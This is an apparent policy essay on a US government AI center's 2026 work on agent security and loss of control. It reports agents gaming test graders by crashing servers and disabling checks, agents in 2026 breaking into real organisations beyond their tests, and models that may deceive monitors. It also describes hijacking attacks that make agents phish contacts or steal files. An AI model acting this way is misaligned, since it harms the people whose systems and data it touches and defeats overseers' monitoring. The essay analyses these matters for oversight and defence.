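CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces hijacking to the design of language models, which take in their developer's instructions, their user's request and whatever they read during a task as a single input.

The team used AgentDojo, an open-source testing framework from researchers at the Swiss university ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. The agents ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best models at resisting such attacks.

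The team added three kinds of harmful task to AgentDojo. Hidden instructions told the agent to download and run a program from an untrusted address, send a phishing email to everyone its user was due to meet, or send all of the user's cloud files to an unknown recipient. The agent frequently complied with all three.

The staff then worked with UK AISI to write new attacks aimed at this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and measured them on the rest, much as the center later did with GLM-5.2. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the strongest older one, so the earlier low rate reflected outdated attacks as much as the model's safety. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, including a bank and a travel service, although the staff had not written them for those settings.

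CAISI staff also tested how repeated attempts affected the success rate of attacks. They used five tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. A single attempt succeeded 57 percent of the time on average. After 25 attempts at each task, the average success rate was 80 percent. If every task had a 57 percent chance of success on each independent attempt, the average would have been close to 100 percent, so the agent must have resisted some tasks nearly every time. The average hides these differences between tasks. CAISI warned that stealing the files worked less often than other tasks but would do far more damage.

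### A public competition against thirteen models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a public red-teaming competition hosted by the company Gray Swan. Three members of the center's staff co-wrote the paper, as did people from UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models, across 41 scenarios in which the agents wrote code, operated a computer or called software tools. The participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model.

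That is a success rate of about 3.2 percent, which is not directly comparable to the 81 percent in the earlier experiment. The 81 percent is the success rate of the best attack after its developers had finished improving it, while the 3.2 percent includes every failed draft by hundreds of people, most of whom were still learning what worked. The lower rate is less reassuring than it looks because a criminal can discard the failures and keep the attack that works.

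CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that some models were much more vulnerable to attack than others, and that more capable models were not consistently more resistant. The researchers also took attacks that had fooled one model and tried them on others. Certain families of attack worked on many models and in many scenarios, perhaps because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. Attacks that had beaten the most resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. This suggests that a testing office with little time should test the most resistant models first.

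The center helped design the analysis. It and UK AISI receive the full dataset, while each developer sees only the attacks on its own models. The authors promised to repeat the exercise every quarter. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, Gray Swan had held further rounds by August 2026, and the center was still one of its partners. The participants try to make agents leak private data, destroy data, compromise systems or spend money, always by planting text.

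### Misaligned objectives in an official notice

On January 8, 2026, the center asked the public for advice on making agents secure. The notice, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), lists three sources of risk specific to agents: hostile data, which can hijack a model in use or corrupt it during training; planted backdoors; and the behavior of "uncompromised models", such as "models that exhibit specification gaming or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives".

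This is the clearest sign in the center's official texts that the older concern survived. The center repeated the examples four days later in NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* and warned that the risks could extend to public safety and national security.

The notice covers three of the four ways the client files could have leaked: the hidden instruction in the bid, the planted trigger and the agent's own shortcut. It largely excludes the disloyal employee, because the center said it did not want feedback on people misusing agents for cyberattacks. Lutnick's statement had the opposite emphasis, since its examples of demonstrable risk were mostly forms of misuse. The center may have left this out because NIST already had separate draft guidelines on misuse. Still, an official who thought misalignment too speculative for the center could have cut the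 clause about it without affecting the rest of the notice.

In this clause, the center asked about misaligned models only where they threaten confidentiality, availability or integrity, the three properties that computer security traditionally protects. Roughly, secrets should stay secret, systems should keep running and nobody should tamper with data. Uploading the client folder plainly breaches confidentiality. An agent that deliberately did its work badly, for instance to avoid being retrained, would be harder to fit under any of the three. When the center mentioned catastrophe, it wrote about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and similar threats, not about systems that people can no longer stop.

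Several of the questions that follow are relevant to misalignment, though the word appears in none of them. The center asked how to confine an agent to a limited environment, which actions should need a person's approval, and whether anyone had working ways to undo what an agent had done. It also asked how defenses would have to change as agents became more capable, and whether the risks differ when a company uses an agent internally. The law that NIST cited as its authority covers the subject. It supports research on best practices for AI systems, "including their safety", and Lutnick's renaming of the center did not change the law.

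The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* counted more than 80 substantive replies to the center's request for information. The center's own *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, May 2026) reported wide agreement that agents bring new threats, that these threats discourage adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. Commenters wanted practical guidance, shared information and standards from the government. The abstract, which covers only the findings the staff chose to highlight, does not mention misaligned objectives.

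### Agents that cheat

By the time of the request, the center had found examples of specification gaming by searching old test logs for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, staff members Hamin and Edelman sorted them into "solution contamination", where an agent gets hold of the answer, and "grader gaming", where it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task.

Grader gaming was most common on the center's internal version of CVE-Bench. In 4.8 percent of the transcripts, an agent passed by crashing the target server with a flood of requests or a similar attack, when the task was to exploit a particular flaw. On Cybench, agents found solutions on the internet in 0.3 percent of transcripts. On SWE-bench Verified, they looked up later versions of the code in 0.1 percent and disabled some of the checks meant to catch a bad repair in 0.2 percent. These figures are lower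 bounds and count only cheating that worked.

The percentages are small, and the center was interested only in whether the scores still measured the intended skill. NIST said in its background to the study that it did not try to judge whether a model knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the rules. It called models' willingness to violate the spirit of an instruction "a separate and important issue". That issue is misalignment, and the staff had some justification for putting it aside, because an office that publishes scores first has to make sure they are valid.

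The background also cites outside work that relates more directly to control. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common tests that models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. If that pattern holds, models will cheat more as they improve.

Hamin and Edelman advised other testers to read their transcripts, close loopholes, agree on which tools an agent may use and state the rules clearly in the instructions. These steps improve the test without changing the model. Explicit prohibitions could also help testers distinguish an agent that misunderstood the task from one that disregarded a limit.

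Hamin and Edelman also co-wrote the competition paper and the summary of public comments. Much of the center's published work in this area evidently depends on a few people.

### Deception as a problem for monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as NIST AI 800-4 in March 2026, is somewhat closer to the subject of loss of control than the center's earlier writing. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and officials from more than ten federal agencies. It sorts the monitoring of AI systems after release into six categories, including whether a system still functions as intended, how people interact with it and whether it is secure.

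Detecting deceptive behavior was the only obstacle they identified under security that did not also affect the other categories. They cited researchers who warned that a model could appear cooperative under observation and pursue its own goals when the risk of detection was low. One workshop participant asked how to tell whether a model was trying "to subvert the monitoring setup it is under, i.e., scheming". Apollo Research had asked national-security agencies to test for the same behavior.

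The quotation may carry less weight than its place in a government report suggests. The participant was anonymous, the quotation comes from notes, and the report is presented as a record of problems that experts raised. It offers no method for detecting a scheming model. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, before Lutnick told the center to concentrate on demonstrable risks, so the question reflects the experts' concerns at that time. However, NIST's editorial board approved the text with the passage still in it in February 2026, eight months after the new instructions took effect.

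Scheming also fits awkwardly under security monitoring. The paper defines that category as looking for weaknesses to "adversarial attacks and misuse", but a scheming model involves neither an attacker nor a misuser. The paper has no category for a system that is itself the adversary. The nearest alternative is functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system works as intended, but a model that behaves as intended only while it is monitored would pass.

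Several ordinary difficulties described in the report would also help such a model. Companies often scatter their logs across many machines and have no mature way of labeling which agent took which action. Human reviewers cannot always keep up with an agent. Rao and colleagues also describe an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. A firm that buys an agent almost never has its training data, so it would be in the same position.

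### Standards and identities for agents

In February 2026 the center began a broader program on agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes its three parts: industry-led standards, together with American leadership in international standards bodies; open protocols that let agents from different companies work together; and research on the security and identity of agents. Officials said the program was needed because customers will hold back from using agents if they doubt that agents are reliable or cannot connect them to their systems.

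NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) does not mention misaligned objectives, although the same office had asked the public about them a month earlier and the announcement points readers to that request. It promises security evaluations to inform the protocols and help consumers compare products. These could include measuring how often an agent leaks files without being told to, which customers would want to know, but the description does not require this.

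The most detailed guidance on agent identity came from another part of NIST, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. On October 27, 2026, its staff and a colleague from the research organization MITRE set out ten principles for the systems that identify agents and decide what they may do, as Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reported. Under these principles, every agent should have its own identity that can be traced to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and people should step in when the stakes rise. The rules on what it may do should be kept outside its reasoning, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

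The paper addresses impersonation, stolen credentials, prompt injection and agents that gradually accumulate more access than they need. It states that "guardrails alone are insufficient". NIST acknowledges that current technology and standards do not yet satisfy all ten principles.

### The same safeguards against a different cause

This is arguably work on loss of control, because limits on an agent's actions are effective whether the agent is obeying a criminal or pursuing its own aim. The case of the firm whose client folder ended up on an unfamiliar server shows how far this argument applies.

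The principle of least privilege gives each program only the access its task requires. If the firm had followed it, the agent could have opened only the folder of bids, which would have prevented both the leak through the hidden instruction and the one to the analysis service. A list of approved outside addresses would have blocked both leaks later, when the agent tried to send the data, because neither the attacker's address nor the analysis service would have been on the list.

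Other measures help only against the attacker. Even if the firm had bought an agent well trained to ignore instructions from strangers, and had checked each bid for white text on a white background, the agent could still have uploaded the folder, because no stranger had instructed it and the bids it read contained no hidden text.

| Safeguard | Agent obeys text hidden in a bid | Agent trades client files for missing figures |
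|---|---|---|
| Training to ignore instructions found in data | Helps, though people have hijacked every model they seriously attacked in the competition | No effect |
| Screening the bids for hidden text | Helps | No effect |
| Access to the bids only | Prevents the leak | Prevents the leak |
| List of approved outside addresses | Prevents the leak unless the attacker uses an approved address | Prevents the leak unless the service is on the list |
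| Human approval before files leave the firm | Works if the person reads the request | Works if the request describes the action truthfully |
| Log that the agent cannot edit | Shows what happened | Shows what happened |
| Separate identity with revocable access | Lets the firm cut the agent off | Lets the firm cut the agent off |
| Hijacking test before purchase | Reveals the weakness | Reveals nothing |

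The security measures that also apply to loss of control are the routine ones, which NIST staff have written about mainly for other reasons. The center has published the most data on agent hijacking, but that research applies least to loss of control. It is relevant only where it leads firms to conclude that they cannot trust an agent's judgment and must limit its access.

The example is also easier than many real cases, because the agent never needed the client files. If the firm had asked it to find out which suppliers its clients had complained about, it would have had access to the folder even under least privilege. The agent also needs to write to suppliers, so their addresses would be on the approved list. It could then email a supplier and offer client information in return for an unpublished price, all within its permissions. The Future of Life Institute (2026), in its reply to the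 center's request, called this a "synthetic insider threat", meaning an agent with legitimate access that pursues misaligned objectives from inside the firm's defenses. A log of outgoing mail would still contain the message, so the institute's argument that conventional detection would miss such an agent altogether is too strong. But somebody would have to read the message and see that it was wrong, and software that looks for intruders would have no reason to raise an alarm.

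### An agent that knows it is under observation

A security team usually gives a new program little access, watches it, and extends its access as its record improves. This makes sense if the program behaves consistently. An agent that behaves well only when observed would pass the trial and receive more access, so the practice would make the firm more vulnerable.

There is some evidence for such behavior. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, cites findings that AI systems can change what they do when they detect an evaluation. These findings do not establish that any deployed agent is waiting for a chance to misbehave, and the paper describes loss of control itself as hypothetical. It proposes seven warning signs of loss of control. Restrictions on access are directly relevant to one of them,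 unauthorized resource acquisition, in which an agent obtains permissions, data or outside help beyond its limits. They are much less relevant to scheming and deception.

One reply to this worry is that if an agent behaves well because it expects someone to notice when it doesn't, monitoring works for as long as it continues, whatever the agent's private aims. The firm gets its comparison of bids and keeps its files. The danger lies in gaps in the monitoring, such as an action that no log records, a weekend when nobody reads the alerts, or a new system that the monitor does not cover yet. Security teams already close many such gaps, but they normally rank them by how likely an outsider is to find them. An agent working inside the firm's systems all day may find different ones.

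Security engineers could also object that their field has never relied on trust as heavily as its critics suppose. Banks, for example, plan for dishonest employees. The center's request mentioned zero-trust design, and DARPA wants its agent sandboxes built on the same principle. After the incidents of summer 2026, the center and two security agencies wrote guidance for dealing with agents that do not cooperate. According to the National Law Review, they told operators to design controls assuming that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The Vanguard USA reported that they told operators to test their monitors by attacking them, and to plant decoys to detect agents that exceed their limits. The guidance also recommends watching closely for any route by which an agent could copy a model's weights, a precaution that no hijacking test calls for.

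That guidance is mainly for organizations that train and test agents, not for a firm comparing bids. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga complained that the agencies wanted monitoring of the model, the software around it, the machine and the network, but not of the access tokens and accounts through which an agent in use acts. He advised firms to keep their records where the agent cannot reach them and to treat its reports of what it did as unproven. The firm comparing bids would therefore check the mail server's log instead of relying on the agent's summary.

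Limits on access give the least protection inside AI companies. In its request, the center asked how the risks of internal use differ from those of public release. In its reply, Apollo Research asked for attention to agents that developers use internally, particularly to automate AI research. An agent that helps to build the next model may need access to source code, large amounts of computing power and the experiments that decide how that model will behave. It might also work on the monitoring software. Least privilege still applies, but the job requires unusually broad access, and a mistake could spread to every product built on the new model. The center's published hijacking research concerns agents that read other people's emails, websites and code.

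## Access to American models, staff, money and freedom to publish

The center has no legal power to inspect the agents that AI companies use internally, or any other American model. It can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. Five developers had agreed by May 2026, but that year the center lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish its findings.

### How a pre-release test works

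Companies give the center access to their models through memoranda of understanding. According to a summary NIST gave its advisory committee in March 2026, the center gets "privileged access" to a model before and after its release, and the developer waives its terms of service so that the center's staff can jailbreak the model and probe it for security flaws. Developers' terms usually forbid ordinary customers from doing this.

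Developers also frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, NIST said in May 2026. A public model will probably refuse to help a tester with a nerve agent, and the refusal doesn't show whether it could have helped. Testing a version that never refuses shows what a criminal could learn by getting around the safeguards.

The center runs automated tests of models' general skills, such as programming and mathematics. It also works with other agencies to measure hacking, chemistry and biology skills that could serve hostile purposes. The developer receives the results in confidence and can use them to improve its safeguards. National-security officials receive findings through TRAINS, the joint taskforce that the center chairs. Its members include the Departments of Energy and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.

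NIST's summary mentions no duty to publish. The company still decides whether and when to release the model. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the center.

By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations under these agreements, some on unreleased models. Very few of the results are public.

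The arrangement suits tests for misuse better than tests for misalignment. To measure what a model can do, testers want its refusals out of the way. To find out whether it deceives its operator unprompted, they need the version that customers will get, because training a model to refuse can change its behavior in other ways too. The agreements allow for both, since they cover models after release. But outsiders may be unable to find a hidden aim by talking to a model. In the exercise that the center's staff described in their paper on monitoring, the team without the training data failed to discover the model's hidden objective. NIST's summary of the agreements doesn't mention training data. ("Privileged access" might include it, but NIST does not define the phrase.)

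The center also has research agreements with outside groups such as RAND, a policy research organization, and METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents work on their own. These agreements can give it access to private benchmarks, so the small office could use a partner's test for misaligned behavior instead of building its own. NIST has not said whether the center has done this.

### The agreements of May 2026

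NIST did not say in its May 5, 2026 announcement which terms changed when the center renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The center may have narrowed the subjects it tests, or it may only have added permission for classified work.

The same announcement added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, published by Tom's Hardware, concluded that every major American developer now took part, although the five participating developers do not include Meta.

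Microsoft's reasons for signing came closest to addressing misalignment. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* quotes a statement by Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, who wrote that good tests show whether systems are "working as intended". A misaligned model would fail such a test, but the risks she went on to name were cyberattacks and other criminal misuse. Microsoft announced a similar agreement with UK AISI at the same time.

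The Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website the same month without explanation, according to Transformer. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, cites unnamed sources who said White House officials had ordered the removal while they completed an executive order on the oversight of advanced models. It is understandable that officials designing a testing scheme would want to keep a junior office from announcing its own.

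The agreements are probably still in effect, because nobody has reported that a company withdrew. But removing the web page that announced them did make the center's work harder to follow, because the terms are confidential and the page was the main official account of who had signed.

### What the halt to publication covered

The Wall Street Journal reported that in June 2026 National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the executive order, which Trump had signed the week before. The center continued to evaluate models internally and coordinate with other agencies.

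The halt cannot have covered every assessment, because the center published those of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. The officials may have exempted Chinese models, or they may have approved the two assessments individually. The president's Action Plan directs the center to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate", so a complete ban on publishing them would have conflicted with the plan. A ban on the Kimi K3 assessment would have achieved little, since UK AISI, which wrote it jointly with the center, could have published its own. The instruction is known only through unnamed officials, so outsiders cannot choose between these explanations with much confidence.

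The center published results on Chinese models but no separate results on American ones. The evaluations it had already published since its first renaming were also all of Chinese models. Its main published findings on unprompted misbehavior in American models came from its review of agents that cheated.

In November the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, wrote that the center "has stopped publishing its research". This seems right for assessments of particular models, since none later than the Kimi K3 assessment has turned up, but it is too broad for the center's work as a whole. In October the center and two security agencies published their practices for incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. ExecutiveGov reported that, according to NIST, these practices draw partly on the center's experience of testing frontier models and their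 safeguards. Some lessons from confidential tests therefore reach the public as general advice, without the names of the models or the results.

The stated reason for the halt had weakened by then. The White House finalized its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. If finishing the framework was the main step in carrying out the order, the center could have resumed publication once it was done. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In November, the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

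The center now advises companies to be more open than it can be itself. The last of the ten practices in NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is "Share Information Publicly", which the agencies want companies to do as early as feasible. According to The Vanguard USA, they also ask companies to voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to the center and the National Security Agency. If companies do, these reports would be the center's first regular source of evidence about loss of control. The public would depend on each company's willingness to disclose an incident.

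If the center's testers found that an unreleased American model had switched off its monitor to finish a task, the developer would learn of it in confidence, and the security agencies could hear of it through TRAINS. The developer might delay or retrain the model. But researchers elsewhere could not check the finding or look for the same behavior in other models unless the developer chose to describe it.

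### Findings in system cards

Such a description usually appears in a system card, where a developer sets out a model's abilities, risks and test results. Transformer compared two from 2026, OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models. Both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that the center found.

This is weak evidence that the center found nothing. Developers decide what to include in their cards, and their agreements with the center keep its results confidential. Transformer reported that the center seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before it went offline, possibly too late for the results to appear in the card.

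Still, readers can learn more about UK AISI's work than about the center's. UK AISI also works by voluntary agreement and has no direct regulatory powers, yet the same companies credit it by name. Confidentiality alone therefore cannot explain the center's absence, unless its agreements are stricter than the British ones. A shortage of staff is at least as plausible an explanation, since skilled people need a long time to find a new weakness in a well-defended model.

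Neither institute's entries settle any question about misalignment. Transformer counted vulnerabilities, and a card could list ten jailbreaks that get past a filter without covering whether the model pursues goals of its own. But the example shows that outside testers' findings can reach the public through a company's own document, and the June halt did not formally close that route.

### Directors and staff

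The center does have staff who know the subject. According to the newsletter Transformer, its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, and people in Washington widely regard its technical staff as among the best there. Two sources told Transformer in July 2026 that the center was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had since the Biden administration. Christiano's presence makes it likely that somebody in the office takes misalignment seriously, but it isn't evidence of how much time the office spends on the subject. The center's careers page lists no misalignment team.

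The center's director has more influence over its work than the director of an agency with detailed instructions. Lutnick's list allows work on misaligned behavior but does not require it, so the director decides how much of it to do.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. He moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job, but the White House forced him out after four days. Officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. The administration was in a dispute with the company, which the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk in March after it refused to lower its safeguards on autonomous weapons. The Associated Press wrote that the administration fired Burns, while MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cited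 the Post's report that it asked him to resign.

His removal may have done harm that outlasts the four-day vacancy. Many of the people with experience testing the most capable models for deception or sabotage work at a few companies, and the center needs some of them. Researchers at these companies now have reason to fear that selling their shares and moving house will not satisfy the White House.

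Chris Fall, who replaced Burns within days, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had then been a vice president at MITRE. He resigned in July after three months, without a public explanation. According to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, a Commerce Department official said that everyone had understood the appointment as temporary. But in April the department had promoted Fall as someone who "brings the scientific leadership needed" for America to lead in evaluating models, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* That praise didn't suggest the post was temporary, though it didn't rule it out.

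Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also led the center in an acting capacity since then. He was reportedly assessing candidates in July, but the center still had no permanent director in November. The Associated Press reported further departures but did not say how many people had left.

The center's second change of name came during this vacancy. The first had come with a new list of tasks, which NIST kept for CAISSI. According to Business Today, Trump's order on terminology required the whole executive branch to avoid acknowledging the term "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. The order also directed the president's science adviser to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" and consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI.

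The main effect on loss-of-control work is a change in vocabulary. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every domain, and much of the debate about permanent loss of control concerns such systems. Federal agencies must now use the same word for a customer-service chatbot. An official writing about the hypothetical systems has to find another term or explain the difference each time.

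### Money

The Associated Press put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart, UK AISI, receives. Transformer put the 2026 total at about $15 million and UK AISI's funding at almost six times that.

The figures differ because Transformer adds a loan to the center's $10 million a year in regular appropriations. The loan is $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the center can spend over two years, or $5 million a year. The comparisons imply an annual budget for UK AISI of $80 million (eight times $10 million) or $90 million (six times $15 million), so the actual amount is probably between the two.

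The appropriation appears to have stayed flat. The old institute reportedly also began with $10 million, when it had no agreements with developers. When the loan runs out, the center will lose a third of its present funding unless Congress replaces the money.

UK AISI also has more than three times as many employees as the center. Because its budget is almost six times as large, it has up to about twice as much money per employee, which it can spend on computing, outside specialists or better pay. No account gives the center's headcount. Five DARPA AI Forge awards of the maximum size in one cycle would cost half of the center's 2026 budget.

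A shortage of money especially limits work on misalignment, because the center has no instruction to study it. An office with a few dozen tests to run and too few people to run them will start with the work its mandate names, here cyber, biological and chemical risks and Chinese models. It will do work that is only permitted, such as studying misalignment, when staff have time.

### Bills to make the center permanent

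No law establishes the center, so a commerce secretary could reorganize or close it without asking Congress. Two bills would change this. The more ambitious, the Great American AI Act, was only a discussion draft as of July 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the draft, which would authorize $100 million for the center. It would also override state AI laws, a provision most Democrats thought too broad. According to Transformer, this left the bill with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, and its sponsors tried to pass parts of it separately.

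In the last week of June, the House Science Committee considered a narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the center's current duties into law. Supporters wanted funding closer to the $100 million, but a House rule stops bills from authorizing more than a limit that the Appropriations Committee sets, in this case $20 million. The Science Committee therefore raised the center's funding in the bill to that limit. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organization, told Transformer that with this money the center could do much the same as it does now, "but maybe a little bit better".

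| Amount | What it pays for or would pay for | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million a year | The center's regular appropriation | Associated Press |
| About $15 million | The center in 2026, including half of the loan | Transformer |
| $20 million | The center under the AI Security and Innovation Act | Transformer |
| $80 million to $90 million a year | UK AISI | Calculated from both comparisons |
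| $100 million | The center under the draft Great American AI Act | Transformer |

MeriTalk reported that Obernolte wanted to make the center a permanent unit within NIST, but his draft bill with Trahan, as Transformer described it, would move the center out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. The center would license and oversee private auditors of AI models. Companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

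The committee's bill only orders a study of such a move. Some lawmakers have privately discussed moving the center to the Department of Energy, War or State instead, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth and may be reluctant to find fault with an American product. A move to the Energy Department would bring the center closer to large computers and national-security specialists, but Transformer expected no move soon.

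A statute would protect the center more than Lutnick's list does but, by Transformer's account, would not add any subject to its work. If Congress copied the present duties into law, the staff would still have to read "demonstrable risks" broadly to study misalignment. A bigger budget might help that research more than legal status would, because it would leave room for work outside the named priorities.

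In June, OpenAI called for the government to give the center more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised the center's capacity for sophisticated testing. OpenAI also has an interest in who does the testing. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that developers might worry about security officials deeming a model risky and slowing its release. The center already works with the companies and cannot stop a release, which makes it an attractive alternative. OpenAI's praise may be sincere, but it is weak evidence of whether the center is strict enough.

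### Closer to the White House

The White House has gradually taken over part of the center's management. In about April 2026, Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to manage it jointly with him, according to a report that Reuters relayed in October. The administration was planning to have three senior officials from the center work at the White House and report to Cairncross and Kratsios. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which may be a later stage of the same arrangement.

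A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leadership closer to where the administration decides AI policy. The events of June give this argument some support. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department's decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, business leaders and Cabinet members. The center had apparently tested the model days earlier, and Fall had been briefed on its abilities, but the evaluations seem to have had little influence. Fall later took part in talks with Anthropic about restoring access, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, were the ones who pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company.

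The center's separation from the White House had therefore not led the White House to listen to it. Officials who work near the president might have been able to explain what the tests meant before he and his advisers acted. Some people told the Associated Press that the move could also bring the center more prominence and money.

Critics fear that the White House will use its position to alter or mute the center's findings, partly to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected to treating model safety as a national-security matter that calls for secrecy. He said this approach overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights, and he wanted officials to explain their decisions in public.

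Events since April support the fear that officials would limit what the center says more than the fear that they would alter its findings. White House officials removed a director because of his former employer, had an announcement taken down and stopped most publication of model assessments. There is no report that anyone changed a test result. The extra funding that optimists hoped for has not appeared, though a few months is a short time to expect it.

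Britain's experience shows that an institute can be close to government and still publish. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of UK AISI, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute's interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. According to Transformer, the institute has influence across government, and companies print its findings in their system cards. But Britain has fewer leading AI companies to protect, so a damaging report about an American model would hurt a British minister much less than it would hurt an American president.

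Whether closeness to the administration helps work on loss of control depends partly on which advisers prevail. Cairncross and Bessent have pushed for model testing to give more weight to security, and an official who worries about cyberattacks has good reason to worry about an agent that hacks without instructions. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment. Neither side's stated concern clearly covers a model that conceals its aims without hacking anything.

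AI companies have also begun promoting private evaluators, whose access they can limit or end. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, asked what role government testing has if companies hire their own examiners. One answer is that government testers do not depend on the companies for income, though this independence is less useful to the public if the testers cannot publish their findings.

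Secrecy also hides how well the center tests agents. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a paper on agent evaluations, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Testers who check only whether the booking is correct may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way, which they can find only by examining every step. The center examined the steps in its 2025 review of cheating and published its findings.

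## How the government responded when agents exceeded their authority in 2026

Lutnick had told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks. Until the summer of 2026, most of the evidence about uncontrolled agents came from laboratory tests. Then agents under test at leading companies began to attack real organizations, which arguably made loss of control a demonstrable risk by Lutnick's standard. In its responses that autumn, the White House gave alignment and control more attention than before but assigned the center almost no work.

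### The breaches

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that the intruders were probably its own agents, which it had been testing for hacking skills. METR, the independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. The center had found similar cheating, on a much smaller scale, in its own test logs in 2025.

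Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, and Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. The misconfiguration makes these cases harder to classify, because an agent that knowingly attacks a real company is misaligned, but one that mistakes the company for part of the exercise is confused. The Associated Press also reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

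The Hugging Face attack weakened the skeptics' argument that rule-breaking in a sandbox need not matter outside it, since the agents harmed an outside company and OpenAI, their developer, did not know for days that they were responsible. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* described such scenarios as "considerably less hypothetical" by that summer. But OpenAI contained the agents once it identified them, so the event probably counts as a deviation on Apollo Research's scale. Skeptics can still argue that nobody has demonstrated the severe degrees of loss of control.

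### The order and memorandum of June 2026

On June 2, more than a month before the breach, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which is mostly about hacking. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump also ruled out mandatory licensing of new models.

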